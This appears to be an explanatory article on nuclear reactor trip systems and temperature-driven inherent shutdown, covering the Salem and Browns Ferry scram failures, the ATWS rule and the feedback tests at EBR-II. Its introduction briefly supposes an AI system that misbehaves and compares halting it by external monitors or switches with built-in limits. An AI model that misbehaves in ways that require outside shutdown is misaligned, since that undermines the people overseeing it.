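# Built-in shutdown and trip systems in nuclear reactors, and the case for built-in limits in AI

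## What has to happen for a reactor to shut down?

A nuclear reactor sustains a chain of atomic fissions at a steady rate and uses the heat, usually to make steam for a turbine. Operators shut reactors down routinely for refueling and maintenance, and they also need a way to stop one within seconds when something goes wrong. Most reactors have a trip system for this, made up of sensors, logic, breakers and control rods, which detects an unsafe condition and rapidly inserts the rods. Engineers call this a scram or a trip. Some cores also have built-in shutdown, meaning that when they overheat, their own physical response reduces fission to almost nothing without a signal or special device. A similar choice arises with artificial intelligence. A separate monitor or switch can halt an AI system that misbehaves, or the system can have built-in limits that work without anyone noticing a problem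 and stepping in.

### The chain reaction

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. If enough of these neutrons split other nuclei, the process sustains itself. Most power reactors contain a moderator, a material such as water or graphite that slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235.

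Whether the chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. When k is 1, the reactor is "critical", which in nuclear engineering means that its power is steady and doesn't imply danger. Power rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1.

The balance is delicate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) training text *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019) follows one generation of neutrons through an imaginary core. It starts with 1,400 fast neutrons, and fissions by fast neutrons add another 140. About 200 then leak out of the core or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. Of the 1,340 slow neutrons that remain, the fuel absorbs 696 and other materials in the core absorb the rest. Those 696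 absorptions yield 1,400 new neutrons, so k is 1.

Control rods contain materials such as boron or hafnium, which absorb neutrons without splitting. If the rods absorb ten neutrons that the fuel would otherwise have absorbed, the fuel absorbs only 686, the next generation has about 1,380 neutrons, and k drops to 0.985. Losing those ten neutrons out of 1,340 is enough to make a steady reactor start shutting down.

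Engineers express the distance from steady running as reactivity, written ρ:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. In the example, the ten lost neutrons give a reactivity of about −0.015.

### Delayed neutrons and the dollar

A reactor would be practically impossible to control if every neutron appeared at the instant of fission. A prompt neutron, one that leaves the splitting nucleus at once, slows down and reaches its next nucleus in about a ten-thousandth of a second, so a chain of prompt neutrons runs through some 10,000 generations every second. With k at 1.001, just above the steady value of 1, power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second.

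Some of the nuclei left over from fission are unstable and emit a neutron only when they decay, on average 12.6 seconds later according to the IAEA. In uranium-235, these delayed neutrons make up about 0.65 percent of the total. If the delayed neutrons have a generation time of 12.6 seconds and the rest have one of 0.0001 seconds, the mean is roughly 0.08 seconds, some 800 times longer than for prompt neutrons alone. The same k of 1.001 then raises power by just over 1 percent a second, which is slow enough for motors, instruments and people to follow.

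This holds only as long as the chain needs its delayed neutrons to keep going. If β is the delayed share, the prompt neutrons alone multiply by k(1 − β) in each generation, and once that product reaches 1, the chain grows without waiting for the delayed neutrons. Putting k(1 − β) = 1 into the formula for reactivity gives ρ = β. Engineers call this amount of reactivity one dollar, and a hundredth of it one cent. The k of 1.001 in the example is a reactivity of about 15 cents. By removing ten neutrons, the rods lowered reactivity by more than two dollars.

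A reactor with a reactivity of one dollar or more is "prompt critical". IAEA training material works through an example at $1.71, counting only prompt neutrons, in which power rises more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500 million-fold in a tenth of a second. No real core could sustain that growth for long, because it would heat up or break apart first. TRIGA research reactors deliberately become prompt critical in short pulses, using fuel designed for it.

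The size of a dollar depends on the fuel. The IAEA gives a delayed neutron share of 0.64 percent for uranium-235 and 0.21 percent for plutonium-239, which builds up in uranium fuel as a reactor runs. In its example, the share for the whole core falls from 0.70 percent with fresh fuel to 0.54 percent at the end of the fuel's life. A reactivity disturbance of 0.003, or 0.3 percent, would be less than half a dollar in a core that fissioned only uranium-235 and well over a dollar in one that fissioned only plutonium-239. Reactor physicists often quote reactivity in dollars because the same disturbance can be minor in one reactor and an emergency in another.

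### Ending fission, then removing the heat

To stop the chain reaction, something has to push reactivity below zero and hold it there. Fission power then drops steeply at first, but takes some minutes to trail off because nuclei formed before the shutdown keep emitting delayed neutrons. Physicists sort these nuclei into six groups, and the slowest group has a half-life of about 56 seconds.

Fission does not stop altogether in a shut-down reactor. Some heavy nuclei split spontaneously and emit neutrons, which a core below critical still multiplies. If S source neutrons enter each generation and the multiplication factor is k, the neutron population settles at S / (1 − k). With 100 source neutrons and a k of 0.8, it settles at 500. This produces a trivial amount of power, which is why careful descriptions of a shut-down reactor refer to "near-zero" fission power.

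Ending fission is not enough, because the reactor keeps producing heat. The US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) puts the energy of an average fission at 200 million electronvolts and notes that about 7 percent of it is released some time after the nucleus splits, through the radioactive decay of the fission products. A running reactor contains a large stock of these products, and they go on releasing this decay heat whatever the control rods do. The amount depends on how the reactor has been running, so three or four days at full power leave far more of it than the same time at low power.

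Decay heat is a small percentage of a reactor's operating power but still a large amount of heat. In a worked example that accompanies the American Nuclear Society's 2005 standard, *Decay Heat Power in Light Water Reactors*, it is 6.1 percent of the earlier operating power one second after shutdown. Interpolating from the example's tables gives about 1.3 percent after an hour and 0.6 percent after a day. For a large reactor that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, these percentages equal roughly 180 megawatts at one second, 40 at one hour and 18 at one day. After about twelve days, decay heat is still 0.24 percent, or 7 megawatts.

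Many sources give rounder numbers. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, for example, gives 7 percent immediately after shutdown, about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day. These fit the same curve, which passes 2 percent after about 17 minutes and 1 percent in a little under three hours. The American Nuclear Society withdrew the 2005 edition in 2014, and the current international standard, ISO's *Nuclear energy — Light water reactors — Decay heat power in non-recycled nuclear fuels*, draws on the American data of 2014, but the older tables are accurate enough to show the scale of the problem.

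If nothing carries the decay heat away, it can damage or melt the fuel long after the chain reaction has ended. Reactors therefore have separate equipment for cooling after shutdown. Some designs use electric pumps to force fresh water into the core. In others, water drains from elevated tanks, or warm coolant rises through a heat exchanger in a pool and sinks back as it cools. Neither a scram nor built-in shutdown removes decay heat, so anyone assessing a claim that a reactor "shuts itself down" also needs to ask where the heat goes.

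### Inherent, passive and active

By the late 1980s reactor designers were advertising "inherent" and "passive" safety, often without defining the terms and sometimes with contradictory definitions. The IAEA gathered specialists at Västerås, Sweden, in 1988 to sort out the vocabulary, which led to its *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). Engineers still use its scheme. The drafters required that no definition allow someone to call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe based on what people knew before the accidents there.

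In this scheme, an *inherent* safety characteristic eliminates a specified hazard through the choice of materials and design concept. The IAEA gives the example of a plant that contains nothing combustible, which is inherently safe against fire whatever else happens during an accident. An inherent characteristic cannot fail in any way, so the safety it provides is certain rather than just highly probable.

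Where the hazard remains, designers add passive or active equipment to deal with it. A *passive* component needs no external input to operate. For example, the pressure in a system pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve. An *active* component, such as an emergency pump that runs on electricity from a generator, needs outside power, force or a signal.

Between fully passive and fully active the IAEA found a range of cases. To move from its normal state to its safety state, a device needs something to start the change, some force to carry it out and some means of continuing afterwards. The more of this the device contains within itself, the more passive it is. The agency distinguished four grades:

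| Category | Needs an outside signal? | Moving fluid? | Moving mechanical parts? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | The metal cladding around nuclear fuel |
| B | No | Yes | No | Air that circulates naturally around the containment and cools it |
| C | No | Sometimes | Yes | A spring-loaded relief valve |
| D | Yes, to start | Sometimes | Sometimes | Control rods that fall by gravity after a trip signal |

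Category D, which the IAEA labels "passive execution/active initiation", combines a trip system with passive safety. In many reactors the control rods hang above the core. Instruments and circuits actively start the scram by releasing the rods, and gravity then pulls them in without a motor. To qualify for Category D, the initiating equipment has to act automatically and run on stored energy, such as a battery. On a strict reading, a scram started by an operator pushing a button doesn't qualify, even though the rods fall in the same way. The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2023, is less strict and allows a passive system to start automatically or manually, although it also calls the 1991 document the most common reference for classifying passive systems.

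A related term is "fail-safe", which applies when a failure leads directly to a safe condition. The IAEA considered the term meaningful only when the kind of failure is stated. For example, rods held up by an electromagnet are fail-safe against a loss of current, because the magnet releases them, but not against a bent channel that stops them halfway.

The 1991 drafting group was just as cautious about the word "passive", which sounds like praise but, the group said, does not measure reliability. Some members did not want to apply it to check valves, which let fluid through in one direction only and need no outside power, because they doubted that the valves worked dependably enough. The group decided that the label should describe how a device works, not how reliable it is, since good or bad engineering can make active and passive devices alike dependable or undependable. A passive device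 can still break or be sabotaged. Active equipment also lets operators make precise adjustments during an accident, which passive equipment often does not.

### "Inherently safe" against what?

Under the IAEA's 1991 definition, a reactor could be inherently safe only if its designers had eliminated every inherent hazard. These hazards include radioactive fission products and their decay heat, excess reactivity that could cause a power surge, and the energy that high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions can release. Removing all of them from a power reactor of practical size appeared impossible, so the agency advised against calling any nuclear plant or reactor "inherently safe" without qualification.

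The IAEA repeated the advice in 2023 and discouraged several other slogans, including "catastrophe free" and "walk away safe". "Walk away safe" could suggest that staff would leave during an accident. The more exact term is "grace period", which means how long a plant can maintain a safety function without action by its personnel. Any figure for a grace period depends on which accidents are considered and what limit is set on the radiation dose outside the plant.

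A designer may still claim inherent safety with respect to one hazard that the design has removed. In practice, engineers often name an accident rather than a hazard. IRSN (2015), the French institute for nuclear safety, described high-temperature gas-cooled reactors as intrinsically safe with respect to loss of cooling, and the IAEA treats "intrinsic" and "inherent" as synonyms. Strictly, this claim is weaker than the 1991 definition requires, because the reactor tolerates the decay heat that makes a loss of cooling dangerous rather than removing it. Still, the claim is properly limited to one accident and leaves open what would happen in another, such as air or water getting into the core.

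"Inherent shutdown", the usual engineering name for built-in shutdown, also uses the word "inherent" loosely. A core that stops its own chain reaction by heating up still contains excess reactivity and still produces decay heat. Its response needs no signal or power, which places it toward the passive end of the IAEA's range, but the response must be large enough and quick enough for the accident in question. Engineers can therefore defend only a narrow claim, that a particular core, starting from a stated power, will survive a particular event, such as the loss of its coolant pumps, without a scram. They call such an event without a scram an unprotected accident.

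## How does an active trip system work, and how has it failed?

An unprotected accident can happen only if the trip system fails to insert the rods. To judge how seriously to take such accidents, we need to know how trip systems work and how often they fail.

### From a sensor to the control rods

Most power reactors are pressurized water reactors, in which high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. The hot water flows through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. If the pumps that deliver this second supply fail, the water level in the steam generators drops. The core is still running normally, but the steam generators will soon be unable to remove its heat.

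In a typical arrangement, four sensors measure the water level, and each has its own channel of electronics. Each channel contains a bistable, a switch that flips when the reading passes a fixed limit, or setpoint. Logic circuits trigger a trip once two of the four bistables have flipped.

In reactors built by Westinghouse, two sets of logic circuits do this in parallel, and each controls a trip breaker. The breakers are heavy switches, one after the other, on the power line to the mechanisms that hold the control rods above the core, so opening either one cuts the power. Current through an undervoltage coil keeps each breaker closed. A trip order cuts that current, and the breaker springs open. Without power, the mechanisms' magnetic latches release the rods, which fall into the core. This typically takes two or three seconds, most of it for the fall.

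In a boiling water reactor, where the water boils in the core, the rods enter from below, so gravity cannot insert them. *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3* (Lanik, 1981) describes how the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama uses water pressure instead. Each of the reactor's 185 rods sits on a piston with its own tank of water at about 100 times atmospheric pressure. Compressed air holds the tank's valve shut, and two electrically powered solenoid valves keep the air in place. A scram signal cuts the current to the solenoids, the air escapes, the tank's valve opens and the water drives the piston up. A rod normally covers 90 percent of its travel in less than three seconds.

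Both designs use electricity to keep the rods out of the core, so any loss of power, even from a blown fuse or a broken wire, causes a trip. If the rods needed power to go in, a blackout could stop the coolant pumps and disable the trip system at once. But minor electrical faults can also shut down a reactor that is working normally.

### Voting and shared causes

Voting limits these false trips while keeping real ones likely. Suppose that each of four channels has a 1 percent chance of staying silent when it should signal, a 1 percent chance of signaling when nothing is wrong, and no connection with the others. The number of votes needed for a trip then makes a large difference:

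| Votes needed | Chance that a needed trip fails | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 in 100 million | 4 in 100 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| 3 of 4 | 6 in 10,000 | 4 in a million |
| 4 of 4 | 4 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |

With two votes needed, a trip fails only if at least three channels stay silent. There are four ways to pick three silent channels and one way for all four to be silent, which gives

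4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or about 4 failures in a million demands. Two-of-four voting also lets technicians take one channel out of service for testing, because any two of the remaining three can still trip the reactor.

The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, but real ones often share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew and a room. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components. If just 1 percent of a channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four, that cause makes the trip fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is 25 times the rate from independent failures. More reliable channels do not solve the problem. If each channel became ten times more reliable, independent failures would cause the trip to fail in only 4 of every billion demands, but the shared cause would still do so in 1 of every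 100,000.

The 1 percent in this example is realistic. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates rates of shared failure from US plant records for 2006 to 2020. In its pooled figures for groups of four components, 0.35 percent of failure events disabled all four and 0.62 percent disabled three. An event that disables all four counts as a failure of each one, so such events make up about 1.4 percent of each component's failures. If each channel fails once in 100 demands, these figures imply that a shared cause would disable at least three of the four channels, leaving too few to trip the reactor, nearly 4 times in 10,000 demands. The data also cover pumps, valves and other equipment, so they are only a rough guide to trip electronics.

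### Salem 1, February 1983

On February 25, 1983, operators were starting up Unit 1, a Westinghouse reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey. The reactor was at 12 percent power when the water level in a steam generator fell below its setpoint. The sensors and logic sent a valid trip signal, but both trip breakers stayed closed. An operator then tripped the reactor by hand. The plant's *Licensee Event Report* (1983) gives the delay as 25 seconds, and *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a later technical report, gives it as about 30.

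The same thing had happened three days earlier at 20 percent power. That time, an operator tripped the reactor only about three seconds after the breakers failed. According to an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, investigators focused on why the operator had tripped the reactor and missed that both breakers had failed. The plant therefore restarted with an automatic trip system that did not work.

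The manual trip succeeded because it used a second coil in the breaker. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage coil, which opens the breaker when it loses current. The manual switch also sent current to a shunt coil, which opens the breaker when it receives current. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributed the failure to excessive wear in the undervoltage devices, caused by improper maintenance. *Fission Stories #106*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticizes the nuclear industry, adds that the breakers had failed as recently as January and that workers then applied an unapproved lubricant, which may have made the breakers stick.

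Plants with the same model of breaker had already reported cases in which one of a pair failed to open. According to the *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), an NRC official acknowledged at a meeting in June 1983 that nobody had tested how long such breakers would last in repeated use.

The redundancy upstream could not help, because every automatic signal ended at two identical devices with the same maintenance problem. The design was fail-safe against a loss of current, but that did not help either, because the mechanism stuck even though the current was gone. After Salem, plants connected the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well. As the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* explains, a breaker can now open when one coil loses current or when the other receives it.

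### Browns Ferry 3, June 1980

At Browns Ferry Unit 3, the electrical part of a scram worked, but many control rods did not go fully in. On June 28, 1980, operators scrammed the reactor by hand from about a third of full power, a routine step in shutting it down for maintenance. On the west side, every rod went fully in except one, which stopped just short. On the east side, most rods stopped partway. The NRC's bulletin to other plants, *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert* (1980), reported that 76 rods had failed to insert fully. Operators needed four scrams over 14 minutes to get them all in.

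The cause was water in large pipes that should have been almost empty. When a piston rises, it pushes about three-quarters of a gallon of water into these pipes. One set served the east side and another the west, and each could hold roughly 300 gallons. Lanik estimated that the eastern set had only about 40 gallons of free space when the operators scrammed the reactor. Those pipes filled up, and pressure built against the pistons until the rods stopped. Before each new attempt, the operators reset the scram and some of the water drained away, which allowed the rods to move a little farther.

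The plant had four float switches that were supposed to scram the reactor if water collected in the discharge pipes, before it could block the rods. However, the switches were in a separate tank on the west side, and the eastern pipes drained to it through 150 feet of two-inch pipe that dropped only about 19 inches. Water could drain out of the tank faster than it arrived, so the eastern pipes could fill while the switches stayed dry. Lanik concluded that the switches could not have given a reliable warning even if every pipe had been clear. Investigators never established why the water had collected, but they thought the most likely cause was an obstruction in a drain or vent.

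The reactor was already on its way to a normal shutdown, so the delay was harmless. Lochbaum notes in *Fission Stories #107* that the outcome might have been different if the reactor had needed to stop within seconds. He adds that the Reactor Safety Study, the government's major risk assessment of the 1970s, had put the odds that a blockage in these pipes would interfere with shutdown at less than 1 in 10 million.

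NRC staff soon found another way the discharge pipes could fill with water. The system was designed to be fail-safe if the plant lost all its compressed air, because the scram valves would open and the rods would go in. But if the air pressure fell only partway, the valves could open slightly and leak without moving the rods. At two gallons a minute from each of 185 valves, the leakage would fill all the discharge pipes in less than two minutes, and after that a scram would not work. The NRC ordered plants to add an automatic scram on low air pressure, and its new design criteria required level instruments that would detect the water in time.

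### The rule on accidents without scram

Regulators had worried about failed scrams for years before these events. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set a goal that such accidents should cause serious consequences outside a plant less than once in 10 million reactor-years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* compares the goal to a speed limit without speedometers, because the commission had no good way to check whether reactors met it.

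In June 1984, the NRC issued a binding rule, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* (10 CFR 50.62). It covers cases where the trip system fails after a disturbance that operators should expect during a plant's life, such as a loss of feedwater. Its central requirement is diversity, meaning that the backup must use different equipment from the trip system so that one flaw is less likely to disable both.

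The requirements vary by reactor type. Boiling water reactors need a separate way to vent the air that holds the scram valves shut, a system that injects a boron solution to absorb neutrons, and an automatic shutoff for the pumps that circulate water through the core. Pressurized water reactors built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox need a second scram system that cuts power to the rods. All pressurized water reactors, including those from Westinghouse, need separate equipment that starts the emergency feedwater pumps and shuts off the turbine.

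This last measure keeps enough water in the steam generators to carry heat away while temperature feedback lowers the core's power, without moving any rods. The rule does not require Westinghouse reactors to have a second scram system, so it relies partly on the core's built-in response if a trip fails. It requires diversity only from the sensor's output onward, so the trip system and its backup may use the same sensors. Raughley and Lanik, who later reviewed the rule for the NRC, concluded that it had reduced the risk.

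### How often trip systems fail

Between 1998 and 2001, Idaho National Laboratory published reliability studies of the trip systems from all four US reactor vendors. No one can observe the millions of trips needed to measure such low failure rates directly. Instead, the analysts went through thousands of reports of failed parts, estimated how often each kind of part failed alone or with others, and calculated which combinations would stop the rods from going in. The results appear in the laboratory's executive summaries for *Westinghouse*, *General Electric*, *Combustion Engineering* and *Babcock & Wilcox* reactors. The ranges cover different versions of a vendor's design:

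| Vendor | Years of data | Failures per million demands, automatic trip only | Failures per million demands, with a manual trip as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 1984–1995 | 20–22 | 4.5–5.5 |
| General Electric | 1984–1995 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Combustion Engineering | 1984–1998 | 6.5–7.5 | 1.6–5.7 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 1984–1998 | 0.8–1.6 | 0.009–0.8 |

These estimates are quite uncertain. For the main Westinghouse design, the estimate of 22 has a 90 percent range from about 6 to 57. The lowest figure in the table, 0.009, depends heavily on the assumption that operators trying to trip the reactor by hand fail only once in 100 attempts.

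Shared causes account for about 95 percent of the estimated failure probability at Westinghouse reactors and 99 percent or more at the others. The breakers that failed at Salem contribute only 7 percent of the Westinghouse total, although they were the main weakness in most earlier estimates. Almost half of that total comes from a pair of circuit cards that control the undervoltage coils. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while it was shut down, and staff found the fault before restarting. A manual trip bypasses these cards, which is why it lowers the Westinghouse failure probability so much.

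At General Electric's boiling water reactors, the problem behind the Browns Ferry failure now accounts for less than 1 percent of the chance that the trip system fails. The solenoid valves that release the air account for a larger share. In 1984, unsuitable material in the valve seats affected all of these valves at one plant. A manual scram uses the same valves, so it could not have bypassed the fault.

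The Babcock & Wilcox results show how much diversity can lower the calculated failure rate. In most of the company's reactors, the main breakers drop one group of rods and a separate trip system drops another, so a fault has to affect two kinds of electronics and two groups of rods to defeat both. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, both systems drop the same rods. Its calculated failure rate is twice that of the other reactors without a manual trip and almost 100 times theirs with one.

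The trip systems described here date from the 1980s and 1990s. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) updated the failure rates of individual parts, including trip breakers and control rods, with data through 2020. Reliability data on the digital electronics that replace older analog equipment are still limited.

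### What a trip system does well

A trip system can respond to any fault its sensors can detect, even before the fault affects the core. At Salem, the signal came from a low water level in a steam generator, well before the fuel could overheat. Designers can add a trip for earthquakes or a failed pump without changing the core, and operators can use the manual switch when they are worried about something no sensor measures. But an automatic trip can't respond to a fault its sensors miss. At Browns Ferry, the float switches could respond only to water that reached them.

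Technicians can also test a trip system while the reactor is in service. Boiling water reactors had to test 10 percent of their control rods every four months, and Idaho National Laboratory believed that this had caught developing valve problems before they became catastrophic. In the Combustion Engineering data, staff found most failures through tests or routine tours of the plant. They found only two because a part failed during a real trip, and neither involved a shared cause. But tests can miss some problems. For example, confirming that a float switch works when wet does not show whether water will drain away before reaching it.

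Finally, control rods are powerful. A full set in a large pressurized water reactor typically provides around ten dollars of negative reactivity, and designers allow for the most effective rod getting stuck outside the core. The rods have to absorb neutrons throughout their travel, and the rods at Chernobyl did not do so in 1986. Temperature feedback usually supplies much less negative reactivity and weakens as the core cools, whereas inserted rods absorb neutrons at any temperature. Even Natrium, a new sodium-cooled design with strong temperature feedback, has trip systems.

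## How can heat alone stop a chain reaction?

Temperature feedback works without a breaker or a falling rod. As a core heats up, its fuel nuclei capture neutrons over a wider range of energies, its fuel and steel expand, and its coolant becomes less dense. Each change alters how many neutrons go on to split another nucleus. If the changes together remove more neutrons from the chain reaction than they add, reactivity drops below zero and power falls.

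Riede and Boeck (2013), in *Numerical simulation of non-steady state neutron kinetics of the TRIGA Mark II*, recorded the power of a small research reactor in Vienna while a control rod moved out of the core in steps. Each step added reactivity, which on its own would have made the power climb indefinitely. But the warmer fuel canceled the added reactivity, so the power leveled off each time. Over nine steps, the power rose from 35 watts to 189 kilowatts, while the fuel warmed from about 35 °C to 130 °C. Above about 55 °C, the power began to overshoot before settling, as one would expect when the fuel takes time to heat up.

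To shut a reactor down, feedback has to take the power from its normal level to near zero before anything overheats. Much of the theory comes from sodium-cooled fast reactors. A fast reactor has no moderator and runs on neutrons that have lost little of their speed. Liquid sodium carries the heat away without slowing the neutrons much. *Integral Fast Reactor Concept Inherent Safety Features* (Marchaterre, Sevy and Cahalan, 1986) describes other advantages of sodium. It stays more than 400 °C below its boiling point at close to atmospheric pressure, and it can remove decay heat by natural circulation when the pumps have stopped.

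The example here is Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), which Argonne National Laboratory started up in Idaho in 1964. It was a small reactor, designed to produce 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. Its core, main pumps and heat exchanger sat in one large pool of sodium.

### How a hotter core loses neutrons

The quickest response comes from the fuel. Uranium-238 readily captures neutrons at certain energies, called resonances, and seldom splits afterwards. Its nuclei vibrate faster in hot fuel, some toward an approaching neutron and others away from it, so a neutron whose energy would have just missed a resonance can now fall within it. The resonance also gets lower as it widens, but the fuel still captures nearly every neutron at its center, so total capture goes up. Physicists call this the Doppler effect. It has practically no delay, because fission releases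 most of its heat inside the fuel. Fast reactors benefit less than water-cooled ones, since many of their neutrons are too energetic for the resonances to matter.

Fuel also expands as it heats. By Marchaterre and colleagues' figures, a meter of metal fuel grows by about 2 millimeters when it warms by 100 °C, and a meter of oxide fuel by about 1.1 millimeters. The same number of nuclei is then spread over a slightly taller core, so neutrons have fewer nuclei in their path and more escape through the sides. This happens almost as fast as the Doppler effect but is harder to predict, because oxide pellets crack with use and metal fuel swells until it presses against its steel cladding, which expands less than the fuel.

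The coolant warms a little later than the fuel. In the metal fuel pins that Argonne was developing, about 63 percent of a change in heat passes through to the coolant in about 0.3 seconds. Oxide pins take roughly ten times as long. The effect of hotter coolant on reactivity depends on the reactor. In most water-cooled reactors the water is also the moderator, so when it expands it slows fewer neutrons and reactivity falls. When sodium expands, more neutrons leak out of the core, which lowers reactivity, but the sodium also slows and captures fewer of them, which in a fast reactor raises it. Leakage matters most in a small core, where every neutron is close to an edge. In a large core the net effect can be a large rise in reactivity, and *Achieving passive safety in even large SFR cores* attributes decades of difficulty in scaling up the safety of small fast reactors to this effect.

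Sideways expansion of the core is slower but very useful. A fast reactor's fuel pins stand in hexagonal steel assemblies whose lower ends fit into a grid. In many designs, neighboring assemblies also touch at pads above the fuel. Hot sodium leaving the core warms these pads, which expand and push the assemblies apart. When the sodium entering the core is hotter than usual, the grid expands and spreads the assemblies from below. Both effects widen the gaps between assemblies, so more neutrons escape.

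The movements are tiny. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) gives the distance between the centers of neighboring EBR-II assemblies as 58.93 millimeters. Steel expands by roughly 18 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so warming the grid by 42 °C widens that spacing by about 0.045 millimeters, less than the width of a typical human hair. The pads respond within seconds of a temperature change at the core outlet, but the grid may take minutes because a large pool of sodium has to warm up first.

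Finally, in many designs, the control rods hang from long steel shafts, or drivelines, that pass through the hot sodium above the core. A five-meter shaft that warms by 50 °C grows by about 4.5 millimeters and pushes its rod that much deeper into the core. However, the reactor vessel also warms and lengthens, though more slowly. If it hangs from the same structure as the rods, it lowers the core away from them. Designers therefore must consider the difference between the two movements, which can change during an accident.

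### The reactivity balance

In the late 1980s Wade and his colleagues at Argonne condensed all these effects into one short equation. Wade and Chang discussed the physics of designing for inherent safety in *Integral fast reactor concept* in 1988, and a paper by Wade and Fujita followed in 1989 on how passive shutdown varies with a reactor's size. MHI (2016), the Japanese manufacturer Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, credits that second paper with the equation, which it uses to check whether a small sodium-cooled reactor would survive without a scram:

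0 = A(P − 1) + B(P/F − 1) + C·δT + ρₑ

P is the reactor's power and F is the flow of coolant through the core, both as fractions of their normal values. δT is the change in the temperature of the coolant entering the core, in degrees Celsius. ρₑ is external reactivity, which is reactivity added by something other than the feedbacks, such as a moving control rod. A and B are in dollars, and C is in dollars per degree. A, B and C are all negative in EBR-II.

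The terms follow from the three things that set the temperature of the fuel:

average fuel temperature = inlet temperature + half the core temperature rise + the fuel's excess over the coolant

The core temperature rise, which is how much the sodium warms as it passes through the core, is proportional to P/F, since doubling the power doubles it and doubling the flow halves it. The temperature difference between the fuel and the coolant is proportional to P alone, because more power needs a larger difference to drive the heat out of the pin. A therefore covers the Doppler effect and fuel expansion caused by the fuel being hotter than the sodium around it. B covers the effects that depend on the core temperature rise, including those of the pads, the drivelines and the density of the sodium. C covers the combined effect of a hotter inlet, which warms the whole core and the grid.

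In normal operation P and F are both 1, the inlet temperature is normal and every term is zero. After a disturbance, power and temperatures shift until the terms again add up to zero. The equation assumes that this happens slowly enough for temperatures and delayed neutrons to adjust, so it gives the state in which the core settles but can miss an earlier peak. It also treats A, B and C as constants, which is reasonable for moderate changes.

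Operators can measure the coefficients without provoking an accident. As they raise the power from zero to full at normal flow and a constant inlet temperature, the feedbacks remove reactivity and the control rods have to supply the same amount. That amount gives A + B. At EBR-II it was only $0.30, far less than a full set of control rods provides in a large reactor. *Experimental and Analytical Study of Loss-of-Flow Transients in EBR-II* (Chang, Mohr and colleagues, 1985) describes further tests that changed the flow and the inlet temperature separately, which made it possible to tell the feedbacks apart.

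Planchon and colleagues concluded that at least 85 percent of the $0.30 depended on P/F. That makes B about −$0.255 and A about −$0.045, or closer to zero if the share is higher than 85 percent. In one set of tests the team changed the flow by 30 percent in either direction and let the power respond. With these coefficients, a 30 percent cut in flow gives

0 = −0.045(P − 1) − 0.255(P/0.7 − 1)

so P is about 0.73. Power falls almost as much as flow, and the core temperature rise increases by only 5 percent. The tests showed the same tendency, with power following flow and the outlet temperature changing little.

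### When the heat has nowhere to go

Suppose the steam plant stops taking heat while the main pumps keep running. Sodium then returns to the core hotter than before. F remains 1 and no rod moves, so the balance becomes

0 = (A + B)(P − 1) + C·δT

Power reaches zero when δT equals (A + B)/C. For EBR-II, C is −$0.0072 per °C, which gives

δT = 0.30 / 0.0072 ≈ 42 °C

A rise of 21 °C in the inlet temperature would halve the power, and a rise of 42 °C would end it.

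Planchon and colleagues also report 42 °C, but their paper gives two inconsistent values for the size of the inlet coefficient, $0.0022 per °C and $0.004 per °F. A Celsius degree is 1.8 times as large as a Fahrenheit degree, so $0.004 per °F equals $0.0072 per °C. Apparently someone divided by 1.8 instead of multiplying. The $0.0022 figure would imply an inlet rise of 136 °C, which contradicts the rest of the paper.

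The hottest part of the core cools down in this accident. At full power, EBR-II's sodium warmed by roughly 100 °C on its way through the core. Once fission has stopped, that rise almost disappears. The sodium then enters the core 42 °C hotter than normal but leaves almost 60 °C cooler than it did at full power. Parts that normally run cool, such as the reflector around the fuel, can warm up slightly. In general, the sodium leaves the core cooler than in normal operation only if (A + B)/C is smaller than the normal core temperature rise.

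Fission stays off only while the sodium stays hot. Decay heat at first warms the pool past the 42 °C point and drives reactivity further below zero. Once the cooling system removes heat faster than decay produces it, and the inlet falls to, say, 30 °C above normal, the balance gives a power of 28 percent. In practice the reactor would settle wherever its power matched the heat being removed. Operators therefore need control rods or some other absorber to bring the plant to a cold shutdown, even though heat alone stopped fission during the accident.

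### When the pumps stop

Loss of flow is a harsher test, because the core overheats within seconds. As the pumps slow, the sodium spends longer in the core and leaves hotter. The heat makes the pads above the fuel push the assemblies apart and lengthens the drivelines, so power starts to fall. But falling power also cools the fuel relative to the sodium, and cooler fuel captures fewer neutrons and shrinks. Both changes add reactivity, which works against the shutdown.

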